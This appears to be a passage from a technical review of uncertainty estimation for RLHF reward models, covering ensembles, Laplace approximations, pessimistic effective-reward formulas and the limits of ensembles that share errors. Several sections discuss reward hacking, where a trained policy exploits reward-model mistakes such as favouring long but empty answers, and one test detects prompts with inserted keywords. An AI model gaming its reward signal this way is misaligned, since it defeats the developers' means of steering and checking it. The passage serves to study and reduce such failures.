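Distance from the training data can still be useful. In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected texts. Reward variance separated these texts from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. Mean reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and a toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58. The comparison did not include distance itself, so it doesn't show whether the inferred reward adds anything to a simple check for unusual text.

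### Reward models trained on comparisons

Developers who train reward models on human comparisons have several ways to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of them and describes a fifth, the mean-variance head, without testing it.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Several small networks score the same frozen features, and their scores differ |
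| Ensemble of adapters | Several copies of the language model, each with a small set of trainable changes, give different scores |
| Dropout | Randomly switching off parts of one network changes its score |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution matches the curvature of the posterior around the best weights of a linear head |
| Mean-variance head | One network predicts both the average reward and its variance |

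Unlike the other methods, the mean-variance head usually measures noise in the reward itself, such as disagreement between people, which would remain with unlimited data. Its variance may therefore not be high for kinds of prompts that are missing from the training data.

This variance is also hard to learn from comparisons. Noise and a smaller difference in reward both move the predicted probability towards ½. A difference of 1 without noise gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 2 with a noise variance of 7.6 gives approximately the same probability. Collecting more judgements of the same pair cannot show which explanation is correct, so the network's estimates depend on assumptions about how rewards and variances are related across different pairs.

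The Laplace approximation uses the same curvature as the audit. For a linear head, the inverse covariance is

H = Σ p(1 − p) Δz Δzᵀ + λI

where Δz is the difference between the two answers' features and λ comes from the prior. Reversing a label affects H only by moving the best weights, which changes p. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. H then depends only on which answers people compared, so reversing every label would leave the reported uncertainty exactly as it was. An adjustable multiplier sets the overall width of the intervals.

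Like the variance in the audit, this uncertainty measures distance from the training data, but it scored best in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* tested. The tests used three datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparison pairs, and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. An ensemble of heads did better on the smallest dataset.

The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the features frozen did much better when the starting model had already had reward training on about 26 million pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, adapters and dropout did better because they also change the features. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.

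These rankings depend on a score that *RewardUQ* introduces. The score counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers' rewards do not overlap, then gives credit for confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. A model with 80% accuracy scores 0.95 if it is confident exactly when it is right, and 0 if it is never confident. An equally accurate model that reports no uncertainty scores 0.40, so the score ranks complete overconfidence above complete caution. That may suit a developer choosing which data to keep, but it is a poor guide for one who wants to prevent rare disasters.

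The test of the intervals is also lenient. It penalises an upper bound on a preference probability only if the bound is below the observed frequency, so an interval from 0 to 1 would always pass. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.01 for the two models it shows in detail, but it had used 0.01 as a limit when selecting settings on validation data.

Separate intervals for two answers can also exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better. If two unusual answers differ by one harmless word, both scores may be very uncertain even though the difference between them is almost certainly near zero. *RewardUQ* compares the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, so it treats the pair as uncertain. Methods that ignore correlations between Q-values have the same problem.

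### Lowering the reward

The simplest way to use a distribution over rewards is to train on its mean. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the posterior mean implies that this minimizes expected regret if the posterior is correct. Developers who also lower the reward where it is uncertain are being pessimistic, either because they care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average outcome or because they do not trust the posterior.

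*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, from June 2026, derives how large the reduction should be. It imagines an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of the reward, p, with a worse one, Q. The adversary pays a cost of τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and p, so large changes are expensive. The lowest total the adversary can achieve becomes the effective reward:

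r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r / τ)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance s², this is exactly

r̃ = μ − s² / (2τ)

Several older rules are special cases of this formula. As τ grows, the effective reward approaches the mean. As τ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest score from any member. If the distribution is normal, subtracting a multiple of the variance is correct, and the formula gives the multiple, which developers had tuned by hand.

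Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| Strength τ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

At τ = 0.1, the normal approximation gives a reward far below −2, the lowest score from any of the ten models. The exact formula also has a drawback at low τ, because it depends almost entirely on the one or two lowest scores. With five models, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. *A Unifying Lens* recommends the simpler formula for small ensembles but reports no experiments.

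Using an adversary is a choice that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The same paper shows that a Bayesian derivation, which treats exp(r/τ) as the probability that an answer is optimal, gives μ + s²/(2τ) for a normal distribution. That would raise the reward for uncertain answers and encourage the model to write more of them. The paper also uses one τ for both the adversary's penalty and the penalty on changes to the language model, which it describes as a simplification.

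*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the penalty for changing an answer's probability by the variance of that answer's reward. The policy can then move freely towards answers whose rewards are estimated with little uncertainty, but has to stay near the starting model on the others. In a simulation with three possible answers and noisy rewards, ordinary training had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 0.15% for training with the variance-weighted penalty.

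They also trained 80 copies of several language models with each method, and the results varied less with the variance-weighted penalty. A stronger overall penalty could explain part of this, since a variance above 1 keeps the policy closer to where it started.

The proof that this method lowers the risk assumes that errors in the estimated rewards are independent, average to zero and have known variances. Banerjee and colleagues built the zero-average assumption into some of their experiments by having a language model give each text a range of scores and defining the true reward as the middle of that range.

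### When reward models agree and are wrong

An ensemble can measure only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each model's score has an error with a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from an error shared by all the models and 0.2 from an individual error. The scores of ten such models have an expected variance of 0.2, which suggests a typical error of about 0.45. Averaging the scores removes most of the individual error but none of the shared error, so the mean has a typical error of 0.91. With a thousand models, it would still be 0.89.

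Reward models that share pretraining can share errors in many ways. If the pretrained network represents a correct proof and a subtly wrong one by nearly the same features, every head trained on those features will give them nearly the same score. Models can also share errors because they were trained on the same comparisons. If people usually preferred longer answers because these contained more information, every model may learn to reward length and so overrate long answers that contain nothing useful.

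An ensemble can miss important errors, and disagreement among its models can also overstate uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same pretrained network, with the same data and settings, and got a wide range of scores for one answer about who created Superman. Some of that range may be meaningless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change its predictions about how answers compare. *RewardUQ* adds a term to its ensembles' training objective that keeps scores centred on zero, so that these constants do not inflate the spread.

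Early studies of reward-model ensembles already found this limit. In 2023, Coste and colleagues compared training on the average score, on the lowest score, and on the average minus a multiple of the variance. According to *A Unifying Lens*, they found that the last two rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions that year but noted that ensemble members can fail in the same way. They also reported that training on the lowest score could do worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

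Pessimism offers little protection when the models share an error. Suppose all ten models give a worthless answer a score between 2.9 and 3.1, while a good answer gets an average of 2.5 with a variance of 1. With τ = 1, the worthless answer keeps an effective reward of almost 3 and the good one drops to 2. The penalty widens the worthless answer's lead from about 0.5 to about 1. New human judgements of the answers that training now favours could reveal the mistake, but a method that collects judgements only where the ensemble disagrees would not collect these.
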